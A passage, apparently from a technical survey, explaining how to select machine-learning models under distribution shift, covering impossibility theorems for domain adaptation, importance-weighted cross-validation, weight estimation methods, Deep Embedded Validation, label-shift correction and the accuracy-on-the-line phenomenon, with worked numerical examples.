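| Small divergence and small λ | Yes, by the bound above | Finite VC dimension |

Threshold classifiers on a line, which predict class 1 below a cutoff and class 0 above it, meet both conditions for the negative results. However small the developer requires λ (or the divergence) to be, there are a source distribution and a distribution of target inputs on which no algorithm is reliable. For any algorithm and any sample sizes, there is a labelling that satisfies both assumptions but gives the algorithm a target error of at least 50% with probability at least one half.

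The theorems also cover model selection by any label-free criterion, because training several candidates and choosing one this way is itself an algorithm that takes labelled source data and unlabelled target data and returns a classifier.

A version of their construction with whole numbers shows why a small divergence is not enough. Suppose the source is the odd numbers from 1 to 2,000, all in class 0, and the target is the even numbers. Two threshold classifiers disagree on a run of consecutive numbers, and the counts of odd and even numbers in any such run differ by at most one. Half the divergence is therefore at most 0.1 percentage points. The target numbers may be all in class 0 or all in class 1. Covariate shift holds in both cases, because no number occurs in both domains. Any classifier's target error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so its error rate is at least 50% in one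 of them. λ is 0 in the first case and 100% in the second.

Reweighting can help in one case and do harm in another, as a second pair of tasks shows. Suppose source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and all belong to class 1 except those between 0.7 and 0.9, which belong to class 0. All target inputs lie above 0.9. Without weights, the best threshold classifier has its cutoff at 0.7 and a source error of 10%. If the source is weighted to resemble the target, only source examples above 0.9 count. They are all in class 1, so the cutoff moves to 1.

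| | Target inputs are in class 1 | Target inputs are in class 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Target error without weights | 100% | 0% |
| Target error with weights | 0% | 100% |
| λ | 20% | 10% |

The source data and target inputs are the same in both tasks. As described, the second task violates covariate shift, because inputs above 0.9 have changed class. The proof avoids this by interleaving source and target points above 0.9, as with the odd and even numbers. Both tasks then satisfy covariate shift and have a small λ, but the learner still cannot tell them apart.

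These constructions rely on target inputs that never occur in the source. Ben David and colleagues remark that giving these inputs a very small source probability would formally create overlap without changing the outcome, because a sample of realistic size would almost never include them. Unlimited source data would include them, so covariate shift with overlap does determine the target labels in principle.

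A fair objection is that these are worst-case results, and the labelling that defeats an algorithm may be rare. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, therefore study average performance under covariate shift. They assign a prior probability to every combination of source distribution, target distribution and labelling rule, and update it on the data. The best possible learner gives each target input its most probable label. Its expected error is

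$$e^*=1-\mathbb E_{x\sim p_T}\Big[\max_y \rho(y\mid x)\Big]$$

where $\rho(y\mid x)$ is the probability of label $y$ after the update. Suppose the data settle the labels of 60% of target inputs and leave two classes equally likely for the other 40%. No algorithm can then have an expected error below 20%. Dong and colleagues also derive a lower bound from the entropy of the remaining uncertainty, which is 8% in this example.

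Averaging over possible labellings removes the emphasis on rare failures, but the result depends on the prior probability of each labelling. A developer who cannot specify those probabilities cannot compute the minimum error. The minimum error also cannot be used to rank candidate models, because it is the same for all of them.

### How much data overlap requires

Real overlap removes the impossibility, but the amount of data required may still be out of reach. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, prove this under assumptions that are very favourable to the learner. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, a set of lecture slides, gives the exact statement. Covariate shift holds, and every input is at least half as common in the source as in the target. The learner also knows a class of VC dimension 1 that contains a perfect target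 classifier. Even so, for some such class, an algorithm that keeps its target error below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ needs

$$s+t\;\ge\;\sqrt{\big(1-2(\varepsilon+\delta)\big)\,|X|}$$

where $s$ is the number of labelled source examples, $t$ the number of unlabelled target examples, and $|X|$ the number of possible inputs. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ black-and-white images of only 8 by 8 pixels. For an error of at most 10% with 90% probability, the formula requires at least 3.3 billion examples. If source and target were the same, the number needed for so simple a class would not depend on the number of possible inputs at all.

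Unlabelled data provably help here. Ben-David and Urner describe settings in which a total sample only slightly larger than this minimum is enough and can consist mostly of unlabelled target examples. The developer then needs only the usual number of labelled source examples, which depends on the VC dimension. Urner (2013) adds in *Learning with non-Standard Supervision* that the algorithm that achieves this reweights the source sample and needs slight additional assumptions. Unlabelled target data can thus replace labels, but in this worst case the developer needs an enormous amount of unlabelled data.

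The difficulty disappears if a classifier is almost perfect on the source. Let $C$ be the smallest ratio of source probability to target probability for any input. Under covariate shift with a fixed label for each input, every mistake is at least $C$ times as common in the source as in the target, so

$$R_T(h)\le \frac{R_S(h)}{C}$$

With $C=\tfrac12$ and a source error of 0.2%, the target error is at most 0.4%, and this bound requires no target data beyond knowledge of $C$. But Ben-David warns that the result may become meaningless when the source error cannot approach zero. In the two-group example, $C$ is 20/70, so the target error is at most 35% for model 1 and 38.5% for model 2. Both limits are correct, but model 1, the worse model, again has the lower one.

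Another way to avoid the large samples is to assume that the boundaries between classes run through regions with few inputs. The developer can then label each target input with the class of its nearest source example. Ben-David states an error guarantee for this method. Its sampling term shrinks in proportion to $m^{-1/(d+1)}$, where $m$ is the number of source examples and $d$ is now the number of input features. With ten features, halving that term takes 2,048 times as many source examples.

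*Domain adaptation* (2012) proves that every learner that must choose from a fixed set of classifiers needs data from the target distribution. In Ben-David's example, many linear classifiers are equally good on the source, but each is wrong in a different region, so the best choice depends on which region is more common in the target. Selecting among trained candidates is a problem of this kind, because in the two-group example the better model depends on the group shares in the target.

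### Choosing a class of models

Developers also choose how complex a model should be, for example how wide to make a network. *Limits of Model Selection under Transfer Learning* (Hanneke, Kpotufe and Mahdaviyeh, 2023) studies this choice for nested classes $\mathcal H_1\subset\mathcal H_2\subset\dots$, each with a known VC dimension $d_i$. The learner has $n_S$ labelled source examples and $n_T$ labelled target examples, where $n_T$ may be zero, but no separate unlabelled target inputs.

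Two quantities describe how well a class transfers. The first, $\mathcal E_i$, is the excess target error of the classifier in the class that is best on the source. Excess error means error above that of the best available classifier. The second, the transfer exponent $\rho_i$, describes how much a small excess error on the source can grow on the target. Ignoring a constant factor, an excess source error of 1% allows an excess target error of 1% if $\rho_i$ is 1, 10% if it is 2, and about 22% if it is 3. For class $i$, the excess target error that a learner can achieve is roughly

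$$\phi(i)=\min\left\{\left(\frac{d_i}{n_S}\right)^{1/(2\rho_i)}+\mathcal E_i,\;\left(\frac{d_{*}}{n_T}\right)^{1/2}\right\}$$

where $d_*$ is the VC dimension of the smallest class that contains the best target classifier. The second expression is what the learner could achieve from labelled target examples alone.

The oracle rate is the smallest $\phi(i)$ over all classes, which a learner can reach if it knows which class attains it. The adaptive rate is what a learner can guarantee from its samples alone. Hanneke and colleagues give a procedure that achieves $\phi(i)$ for the smallest class containing the best source classifier, and they prove that no procedure can guarantee better in general. Without a shift, the two rates are usually close. Under a shift, a smaller class may transfer much better than the one containing the best source classifier, and the learner may be unable to tell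 this from its samples.

The proof uses two classes of VC dimension 1 and noiseless labels, for which the exponent in the rate is $1/\rho_i$ instead of $1/(2\rho_i)$. Suppose one class has a transfer exponent of 1, the other has a transfer exponent of 3, and the learner has a million source examples. Ignoring constant factors, the oracle rate is one error in a million, while the adaptive rate is one in a hundred. Adding up to nine labelled target examples would not change these rates. Increasing the larger exponent widens the gap without limit.

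The gap comes from two narrow regions of the input space that are so rare in the source that the sample will probably miss both. The competing classifiers in the first class differ on one region, and those in the second class differ on the other. One of the regions is much more common in the target, so a wrong guess there adds far more to the target error. A learner that knew which region this was could choose the class whose classifiers differ on the other one.

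In this construction, a large enough sample of unlabelled target inputs would show which region is more common, so the theorem does not establish what a developer with many such inputs could achieve. Hanneke and colleagues prove a second result in which the exponents are fixed and the learner does not know which class's best source classifier carries over to the target. In that setting, any learner with ten labelled target examples can have an excess target error of 5% with probability at least one quarter.

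## When does reweighting labelled source data give the right answer?

Reweighting the labelled source examples gives the right target error, up to sampling error, when covariate shift holds, the source covers every kind of target input, and the weights are accurate. If only the class proportions have changed, weights that depend on the class also give the right target error. Unlabelled target inputs can be used to estimate the weights in both cases, but not to determine which case applies.

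### The importance-weighted error

Target error is an average over target inputs, but it can be rewritten as an average over source inputs. Let the importance weight $w(x)=p_T(x)/p_S(x)$ be the ratio of an input's target probability to its source probability. Then

$$R_T(h)=\int p_T(x)\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\ell(h(x),y)\,dx=\int p_S(x)\,w(x)\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\ell(h(x),y)\,dx=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim p_S}\big[w(x)\,\ell(h(x),y)\big]$$

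The derivation assumes covariate shift, because the same $p(y\mid x)$ has to describe both source and target. It also assumes overlap, because replacing $p_T(x)$ with $p_S(x)\,w(x)$ only works where $p_S(x)$ is not zero.

In the two-group example, group A's weight is 30/80 = 0.375 and group B's is 70/20 = 3.5. With 1,000 held-out source examples, the calculation looks like this:

| | Group A | Group B | Unweighted error | Weighted error |
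|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples | 800 | 200 | | |
| Weight of each example | 0.375 | 3.5 | | |
| Mistakes by model 1 | 40 | 60 | 10% | 22.5% |
| Mistakes by model 2 | 80 | 30 | 11% | 13.5% |

Model 1's weighted error is (40 × 0.375 + 60 × 3.5)/1,000 = 0.225. Weighting changes which model is selected, and each model's weighted error equals its true target error.

Shimodaira proposed these weights in 2000 for training models under covariate shift. If none of the candidate models is exactly right, unweighted training may not converge to the best one for the target. Weighted training does, but it can be unstable when data are limited. A common compromise is to raise each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1, where 0 means no weighting and 1 means full weighting.

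Choosing λ is a model selection problem. Shimodaira used a modified Akaike information criterion, which scores a model by how well it fits the data, with a penalty for complexity. *High-Dimensional Importance-Weighted Information Criteria* (2025) develops a related criterion for deciding when an algorithm should stop adding variables to a regression with very many candidates. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) argues that choosing a single λ ignores uncertainty about how much to correct.

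### Importance-weighted cross-validation

Criteria of this kind were restricted to particular models and losses, and Sugiyama and colleagues found none that could be used for classification. Their importance-weighted cross-validation works with any loss, model or training method. It has three steps:

1. Estimate the weight of every labelled source example from the source and target inputs.
2. Run ordinary V-fold cross-validation on the source for each candidate setting, and record the loss on each left-out example.
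3. Multiply each loss by the example's weight, average the results and choose the setting with the lowest average.

In the notation used earlier for ordinary cross-validation, the estimate is

$$\hat R_w=\frac1V\sum_{j=1}^V\frac1{|A_j|}\sum_{i\in A_j}w(x_i)\,\ell\big(h_{-j}(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Each model is trained without the left-out example it is tested on, so the derivation above applies to that example's weighted loss. When each part contains a single example, the expected value of the estimate equals the expected target risk of a model trained on one example fewer. The proof assumes that the weights are finite and known. Sugiyama and colleagues point out that an unbiased estimate may still vary too much to select models well.

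Weighting the validation clearly helped in their simulations. In the line-fitting problem described earlier, it reduced the mean test error from 0.356 to 0.077, close to the 0.069 achieved by using the test error itself to choose the model. In a second problem, with two classes of points on a plane, the average error rates were 13.2% with ordinary cross-validation, 10.8% with the weighted version and 9.0% with the test error. Estimating the weights from 100 or 500 unlabelled inputs made little difference, but the inputs had only one or two dimensions.

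The evidence from real data is weaker. Sugiyama and colleagues used 14 sets of brain recordings from five people, in which a classifier had to tell two intentions apart. The labelled and unlabelled recordings came from different sessions, and the candidates were values of λ from 0 to 1. Weighted cross-validation gave lower error than ordinary cross-validation on three sets and the same error on the other 11. The largest improvement was 1.3 percentage points, which is one or two examples in a test set of 112. Compared with no weighting at all, weighted cross-validation did better on five sets and worse on one. On three of those five, ordinary cross-validation gave the same error, so the gain there came from weighting the training data, not the validation.

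Weighted validation also requires target inputs when the model is selected. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes this weighting as the remedy for biased cross-validation, but tunes its own methods on source data alone, on the grounds that a practitioner has to do so before deployment.

### Estimating the weights

Most methods estimate the ratio of the target and source input distributions directly, instead of modelling each distribution separately and dividing one by the other. Separate modelling works poorly when inputs have many features, because estimating a distribution in many dimensions is hard.

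One approach trains a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If it gives input $x$ a probability $M(x)$ of coming from the source, and there are $n_S$ source and $n_T$ target inputs, Bayes' rule gives

$$w(x)=\frac{n_S}{n_T}\cdot\frac{1-M(x)}{M(x)}$$

With 1,000 inputs from each domain, group B has 200 source and 700 target inputs, so $M$ should be 22.2% there, which gives the correct weight of 3.5. An overconfident classifier that puts $M$ at 10% gives a weight of 9. The classifier therefore has to be well calibrated as well as accurate.

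Kernel mean matching weights each source input without using a classifier. It chooses the weights so that the weighted source averages of many smooth functions are as close as possible to the target averages. The user must set how smooth these functions are, using a number called the kernel width. The method gives weights only for the source inputs it was fitted to.

Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues, in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*, propose a third method, KLIEP. It writes the weight as a sum of bell-shaped bumps $\varphi_l$, centred on up to 100 target inputs, and finds the heights $\alpha_l\ge 0$ that solve

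$$\max_{\alpha}\;\sum_{j=1}^{n_T}\log \hat w(x_j^T)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac1{n_S}\sum_{i=1}^{n_S}\hat w(x_i^S)=1,\qquad \hat w(x)=\sum_l\alpha_l\,\varphi_l(x)$$

Large weights where target inputs are common improve the objective. The weights must average 1 over the source, so they cannot grow everywhere. The problem is convex, so a solver will not get stuck at a poor local solution.

All of these methods have their own settings, which the developer must choose before using the weights to select a model. Weighted cross-validation cannot compare sets of weights, because it takes the weights as given. Choosing the setting with the lowest weighted validation error therefore favours bad weights. In the two-group example, weights of 1.25 for group A and 0 for group B would give model 1 an error of only 5%.

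Judging the weights on inputs alone avoids this problem. KLIEP can be tuned by leaving out some target inputs, fitting the weights on the rest and computing the average log weight of those left out. A classifier that separates source from target can also be tuned on held-out inputs, since the developer knows which domain each one came from. Ordinary cross-validation is justified here because the left-out inputs have the same distribution as the inputs used for fitting.

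Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues compared these methods on nine datasets with artificially created shifts. They trained each model on 100 weighted examples and tuned it by weighted cross-validation. In the table, an error of 1.00 means the same error as without weights.

| Method for estimating weights | Average relative test error |
|---|---|
| KLIEP, tuned on target inputs | 0.94 |
| Kernel mean matching, width 0.01 | 1.00 |
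| Kernel mean matching, width 0.3 | 0.98 |
| Kernel mean matching, width 1 | 1.20 |
| Logistic regression that separates source from target | 1.06 |
| Separate estimates of the two distributions | 1.07 |

Even the best method reduced error by only 6% on average, and three of the six rows are worse than using no weights. The best kernel width also varied by dataset. A width of 1 nearly doubled the error on one but gave 0.93 on another.

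### The cost in precision

Weighting makes the estimate depend heavily on a small part of the sample. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the two-group example, the average squared weight is 0.8 × 0.375² + 0.2 × 3.5² = 2.56, so 1,000 source examples count for about 390. Larger shifts reduce this number much further. If group B made up only 1% of the source, its weight would be 70, and 1,000 source examples would count for about 20.

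The effective sample size depends only on the weights, so it is a rough guide to the precision of a particular model's error estimate. Model 1's estimate of 22.5% has a standard error of 2.6 points, the same as an estimate from about 250 labelled target examples. This is below the effective sample size of 390 because most of model 1's mistakes are in group B, where the weights are large. For model 2, the equivalent number of labelled target examples is about 320.

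Flattening the weights, as Shimodaira did in training, reduces some of this variance but adds bias. If we take the square root of each weight and rescale the results to average 1, the effective sample size rises from 390 to 747. The estimated errors become 15.8% for model 1 and 12.2% for model 2. Both are too low, particularly model 1's, but the ranking is still correct. If the models' true errors were closer together, the same bias could reverse the ranking.

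### Deep Embedded Validation

Images have so many dimensions that source and target may barely overlap, and a classifier can often separate them almost perfectly. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* therefore proposes computing the weights from a network's learned features. This method, Deep Embedded Validation, is meant for networks trained to make source and target features similar.

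The argument starts from a bound on the variance of a single weighted loss, for losses between 0 and 1:

$$\operatorname{Var}[w\ell]\;\le\;d_{\alpha+1}(p_T\,\|\,p_S)\,R_T^{\,1-1/\alpha}-R_T^2$$

Here $d_{\alpha+1}$ is an exponential form of the Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. For $\alpha=1$ it is the average squared weight, which is 2.56 in the two-group example. Adaptation usually brings the feature distributions closer together but leaves the input distributions unchanged, so the bound should be smaller for weights based on features than for weights based on inputs.

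For each candidate network, the developer trains a small classifier to separate source training features from target features. Its probabilities give a weight $W_i$ for each source validation example, and multiplying by the example's loss gives $L_i=W_i\ell_i$. The method then adds a correction known as a control variate:

$$\hat R_{\text{DEV}}=\operatorname{mean}(L)+\eta\,\big(\operatorname{mean}(W)-1\big),\qquad \eta=-\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(L,W)}{\operatorname{Var}(W)}$$

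The correction uses the fact that correct weights average 1 over the whole source distribution. Suppose a validation sample of 1,000 happens to contain 220 examples from group B instead of 200. The average weight is then 1.0625, and model 1's weighted error is 24.6%, which is too high. For model 1, η is −0.33, so the correction subtracts 0.33 × 0.0625, or 2.1 points, and brings the estimate back to 22.5%. Over repeated samples, the correction reduces the variance of model 1's estimate by about a quarter.

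In the paper's own test on adapting from computer-rendered images to photographs, the selected model had 72.4% accuracy, compared with 72.6% for the model chosen using target labels. Without the control variate, accuracy was 70.2%.

The correction can also make the estimate unstable. It is equivalent to fitting a straight line to a plot of $L_i$ against $W_i$ and reading off the line's height at a weight of 1. This is a sensible adjustment if the weights are spread around 1, but if they cluster elsewhere, the line must be extrapolated to reach 1.

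Suppose the features separate the domains so well that every source validation example has a weight near 0 except one, whose weight is 0.5. That example then determines the estimated error. If the model gets it wrong, the line has a slope of about 1 and the estimate is about 100%, whereas if the model gets it right, the estimate is about 0%.

Extrapolation can happen even when the features match well. Suppose a slightly biased domain classifier gives weights that average 1.05 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the weighted losses have a standard deviation of 0.3. With 100 validation examples, a correlation of 0.1 between losses and weights can easily arise by chance. That correlation makes η equal to −3 and lowers the estimated error by 15 points. If the weighted error was 10.5%, the final estimate is −4.5%, which is impossible because an error rate can't be negative.

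Such errors are especially harmful for ranking because each candidate has its own features and therefore its own weights. Weights based on the inputs are the same for all candidates, so when they misrepresent the target, they do so in the same way for each.

A more basic problem is that covariate shift must now hold for the features. The paper states that its estimate is unbiased without making this a separate condition, but Johansson and colleagues pointed out that it does not follow from covariate shift in the inputs. In the two-group example, suppose that model 1's features have the same distribution in groups A and B. The source and target feature distributions then match, so every weight is 1 and the estimate for model 1 is its source error of 10%, although its target error is 22.5%.

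The earlier example in which matching the domains swapped the classes is worse. Every $L_i$ is 0, so the estimated error is also 0, but the true target error is 100%. Any network that makes no mistakes on the source validation set gets an estimate of 0, however the source examples are weighted.

The paper offers some evidence that weights based on features can be informative. In one test, the source had 31 classes of office objects and the target only 10, so examples from the other 21 should have received low weights. They mostly did, but desktop computers received a high weight. The paper attributes this to their resemblance to laptops and monitors, which were in the target.

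### Target inputs that have no counterpart in the source

Weights cannot make up for labels that the source doesn't contain. Suppose 10% of target inputs belong to a group C that never occurs in the source, and groups A and B share the other 90% in the same 30/70 ratio as before. A and B then make up 27% and 63% of the target. They contribute 0.27 × 5% + 0.63 × 30% = 20.25 points to model 1's error and 12.15 points to model 2's. Group C could add anything from 0 to 10 points to each model's error.

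| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No mistakes in group C | 20.25% | 12.15% |
| Only mistakes in group C | 30.25% | 22.15% |

The developer can therefore determine each model's error only to within 10 points, and can no longer be sure which model has the lower error. If model 1 is always right in group C and model 2 is always wrong there, model 1 has the lower error, 20.25% against 22.15%.

Unlabelled data can sometimes still show which model is better. Model 2 leads by 8.1 points on groups A and B, and in group C that lead can shrink only on inputs where the two models disagree. If they disagree on fewer than 81% of group C's inputs, model 2 must be better overall. If they disagree on 40%, its overall lead is between 4.1 and 12.1 points.

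Weighting methods return a single number here, which depends on how they handle the missing group. With exact weights, the plain weighted average for model 1 is 20.25%, which amounts to assuming no mistakes in group C. Rescaling the weights to average 1 gives 22.5%, which amounts to assuming that group C has the same error rate as the rest of the target. The control variate in Deep Embedded Validation gives 23.55%, because it corrects for the low average weight as if it were sampling error. All three figures are possible, but none is based on any information about group C.

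If the weights are accurate, their average over the source data equals the share of the target that the source covers, which is 0.9 here. An average below 1 can therefore warn that the source misses part of the target. KLIEP forces the average to 1, which removes this warning.

The covariate shift assumption can fail even when overlap holds. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) simulates a case in which a hidden variable affects both the outcome and which source examples have labels. For instance, doctors might order a biopsy only for patients who worry them for reasons not in the record. Patients with a biopsy would then be sicker than others with the same record, and weights computed from the records could not correct for this.

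### Recovering class proportions under label shift

Under label shift, a model's error rate within each class stays the same. Only the class proportions are unknown, and the importance weight $w(y)=p_T(y)/p_S(y)$ depends only on the class. Sugiyama and colleagues note that weighted cross-validation remains almost unbiased with these weights.

Suppose 20% of source patients have a disease. Model 1 flags 90% of patients with the disease and 20% of those without it. Model 2 flags 70% and 5%. On the source, model 1's error is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 20% = 18%, and model 2's is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%, so source validation picks model 2.

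Suppose model 1 flags 69% of target patients. If π is the share of all target patients who have the disease, then 0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.69, so π is 70%.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Error with 20% positives (source) | 18% | 10% |
| Error with 70% positives (target) | 13% | 22.5% |

The ranking reverses. A rough estimate of π would have been enough to discover this, because model 1 is better whenever π is above 43%. Estimating the errors themselves requires knowing π more precisely.

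Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extend this calculation to any number of classes. Let $C_{ij}$ be the share of source examples that a classifier assigns to class $i$ and that belong to class $j$. These shares form the confusion matrix. Let $\mu_i$ be the share of target inputs that the classifier assigns to class $i$. The class weights then solve a system of linear equations:

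$$\mu=C\,w\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \hat w=\hat C^{-1}\hat\mu$$

For model 1, this gives a weight of 3.5 for patients with the disease and 0.375 for those without it. The classifier need not be accurate or well calibrated. Besides label shift, the method requires that every class in the target occurs in the source and that the confusion matrix is invertible. With two classes, invertibility means that the classifier flags positives and negatives at different rates.

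A nearly non-invertible matrix is also a problem. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) warns that inversion can amplify small errors in the matrix. Errors in the flagged share grow too. For model 1, an error of one point in the flagged share changes the estimate of π by 1.4 points. For a classifier that flags 55% of positives and 45% of negatives, it changes the estimate by 10 points. Lipton and colleagues prove a bound that reflects this, which holds with high probability once there are enough source examples:

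$$\|\hat w-w\|^2\;\le\;\frac{c}{\sigma_{\min}^2}\left(\frac{\|w\|^2\log n}{n}+\frac{k\log m}{m}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of labelled source examples, $m$ the number of target inputs, $k$ the number of classes and $c$ a constant. The smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, $\sigma_{\min}$, is zero when the matrix has no inverse. They suggest estimating the weights with whichever classifier has the largest $\sigma_{\min}$. In the example, this is model 1, with a value of 0.17 compared with 0.14 for model 2. The rule selects a classifier for measuring class proportions, and that classifier may not be the best one to use on patients.

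Sampling error can produce negative weights. If model 1 flagged only 15% of target patients, the equation would give π = −7%. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero. With a large sample, however, a negative weight is evidence against label shift, because model 1 should flag at least 20% of patients in any mixture of the two classes.

### Expectation-maximisation

The confusion matrix uses only the predicted class and ignores the classifier's confidence. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002), use the probabilities. Their method starts from the source proportions and alternates between two steps until the estimate stops changing:

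$$q_k(y)=\frac{\dfrac{\hat p_T(y)}{p_S(y)}\,f_y(x_k)}{\sum_{y'}\dfrac{\hat p_T(y')}{p_S(y')}\,f_{y'}(x_k)},\qquad \hat p_T(y)\leftarrow\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m q_k(y)$$

The first step adjusts each predicted probability $f_y(x_k)$ to the current estimate of the class proportions. The second averages the adjusted probabilities over the target inputs to get a new estimate.

In the example, 53% of the source patients whom model 1 flags have the disease, compared with 3% of those it does not flag. If the method uses these probabilities, the estimated share of target patients with the disease rises from 20% to 37%, 52% and 61% in the first three rounds, and converges to 70%.

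*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proves that the estimate converges to the true proportions as data increase if the classifier is calibrated on the source and its soft confusion matrix is invertible. The soft confusion matrix is built from predicted probabilities instead of predicted classes. Calibration here applies to the whole list of class probabilities, which is stricter than calibration of the top prediction. The developer can assess it with source labels because it concerns only the source.

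In one of their examples of miscalibration, two classes are equally common in the source, and a classifier is right on 80% of each but always reports 90% confidence. If one class makes up 90% of the target, the method estimates its share at only 80%. The error is proportional to the size of the shift, so it's largest when the correction matters most.

The method is usually more precise than inverting a confusion matrix when the classifier is well calibrated. Garg, Wu and colleagues found that it reduced the mean squared error of the weights by a factor of 2 to 10, depending on the shift. They attribute the improvement to information that the confusion matrix discards.

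### Recent work on estimating label shift

Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, start from the predictions that a classifier is most confident about. They take the class proportions among those predictions, then go through the remaining inputs from most to least confident, updating the proportions after each one. They tested the method on ten classes of small photographs, with 2,500 labelled examples for calibration:

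| Mean squared error of the weights (× 1,000) | Confusion matrix | Expectation-maximisation | Incremental update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe shift, no calibration | 5.3 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
| Severe shift, calibrated by temperature scaling with class biases | 4.7 | 3.2 | 2.1 |

Calibration matters more here than the choice between the two methods that use probabilities. Without calibration, a regularised form of the older confusion-matrix approach is the most accurate.

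Zhang and colleagues also report that adjusting a classifier's predictions with the estimated proportions did not reliably improve the classifier. Under severe shift, accuracy rose slightly, but average recall across classes fell considerably. The proportions may still be useful for selection, which only requires multiplying each candidate's error rate within each class by the estimated share of that class.

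In *Efficient Inference Under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Lee, Ma and Zhao (2025) study how to estimate any average over the target population, such as a model's target error, as precisely as possible. One of their earlier estimators started from a guess at the weights. It remained valid when the guess was wrong, but could then be very imprecise. The new method estimates the weights from the data instead. Unlike the confusion-matrix method, it also works for numerical outcomes.

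All these methods need enough target inputs. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) covers cases with too few, where someone has already proposed a correction, for example from domain knowledge. It tests the proposed correction against labelled target outcomes as they arrive.

### What happens when label shift is false

A small violation of label shift need not seriously distort the estimated class proportions. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (Lecestre, 2025) considers a target in which most inputs satisfy label shift but a small share comes from another distribution. The resulting error in the maximum-likelihood estimate, which expectation-maximisation computes, depends on the size of this share and not on what those inputs look like. But even when the proportions are accurate, each model's performance on those inputs remains unknown. If they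 make up 5% of the target, each model's error is still uncertain by 5 percentage points.

A larger violation can make the calculation badly wrong. Suppose the target still has 20% positives, but a new scanner makes model 1 flag 64% of healthy patients instead of 20%. Model 1 again flags 69% of all patients, so the calculation again gives 70% positives. It estimates errors of 13% for model 1 and 22.5% for model 2, and therefore selects model 1. If the scanner does not affect model 2, the true errors are 53% for model 1 and 10% for model 2.

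Comparing the candidates' estimates can expose this mistake. Model 2 would flag 18% of target patients, which implies 20% positives, while model 1's predictions imply 70%. Under label shift, the two estimates should agree, apart from sampling error. Lipton and colleagues propose a more general check, which is to weight the source inputs by the estimated class weights and test whether they resemble the target inputs.

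These checks can refute label shift but not confirm it. Suppose the scanner also makes model 2 flag more healthy patients, so that model 2 flags 50.5% of target patients. Both models' flag rates then imply that 70% of target patients are positive, so comparing them does not reveal the problem. The true errors are 53% for model 1 and 42.5% for model 2, but we would still select model 1, with an estimated error of 13%.

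## When does accuracy on source data rank models correctly?

The simplest selection criterion is accuracy on held-out source data, which requires no target inputs. It ranks models correctly when target accuracy rises with source accuracy, as it regularly does on many benchmarks. The criterion is much less reliable among candidates with nearly equal source accuracy. It can also lead to the wrong choice when some candidates achieve their source accuracy by relying on patterns that are misleading on the target.

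### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each model's target accuracy against its source accuracy. On many datasets the points fell close to a straight line:

$$\Phi^{-1}\big(A_T(h)\big)\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}\big(A_S(h)\big)+b$$

Here $A_S$ and $A_T$ are source and target accuracy, and all models share the same slope $a$ and intercept $b$. The probit transformation $\Phi^{-1}$ turns an accuracy into a position on a standard bell curve, mapping 50% to 0, 90% to 1.28 and 95% to 1.64. The accuracies fit a line more closely after this transformation.

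CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-10.1 is a later attempt to collect similar photographs in the same way. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports a line relating probit-transformed accuracies on the two datasets, with a slope of 0.842 and an intercept of −0.216. A model with 90% source accuracy should therefore have about 80.6% target accuracy, and one with 95% should have 87.9%. Source accuracy overestimates target accuracy by seven to nine points in these cases, but any line with a positive slope preserves the ranking.

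Miller and colleagues measured the fit by R², the share of the variation in transformed target accuracy that the line accounts for:

| Source | Target | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same classes from another image database | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet, a large photograph collection | A repeat collection | 0.996 | 219 |
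| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife photographs | New cameras, pretrained models | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife photographs | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

In most of these tests, changing hyperparameters, training time or the amount of source data moved models along the line relating source accuracy to target accuracy. This supports selecting models by source accuracy, because developers typically choose among such variants.

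But there were clear exceptions. In Camelyon17, a task of finding tumours in tissue samples, the target images come from a hospital not in the source data. Models with 95% source accuracy had target accuracies from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

On the wildlife photographs, pretrained models and models trained from scratch fell on different lines relating source accuracy to target accuracy. The relationship also depended on weight decay, a setting that limits the size of a network's weights. Source accuracy can't reliably rank two models that lie on different lines.

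### A setting in which the line follows from theory

Miller and colleagues prove that a near-linear relationship arises in a simple model with two equally common classes. In the source, the inputs of each class follow a bell curve with spread $\sigma$ in every direction, centred at $\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other. In the target, $\mu$ becomes $\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and the spread becomes $\gamma\sigma$. For a linear classifier through the origin, chosen independently of $\Delta$,

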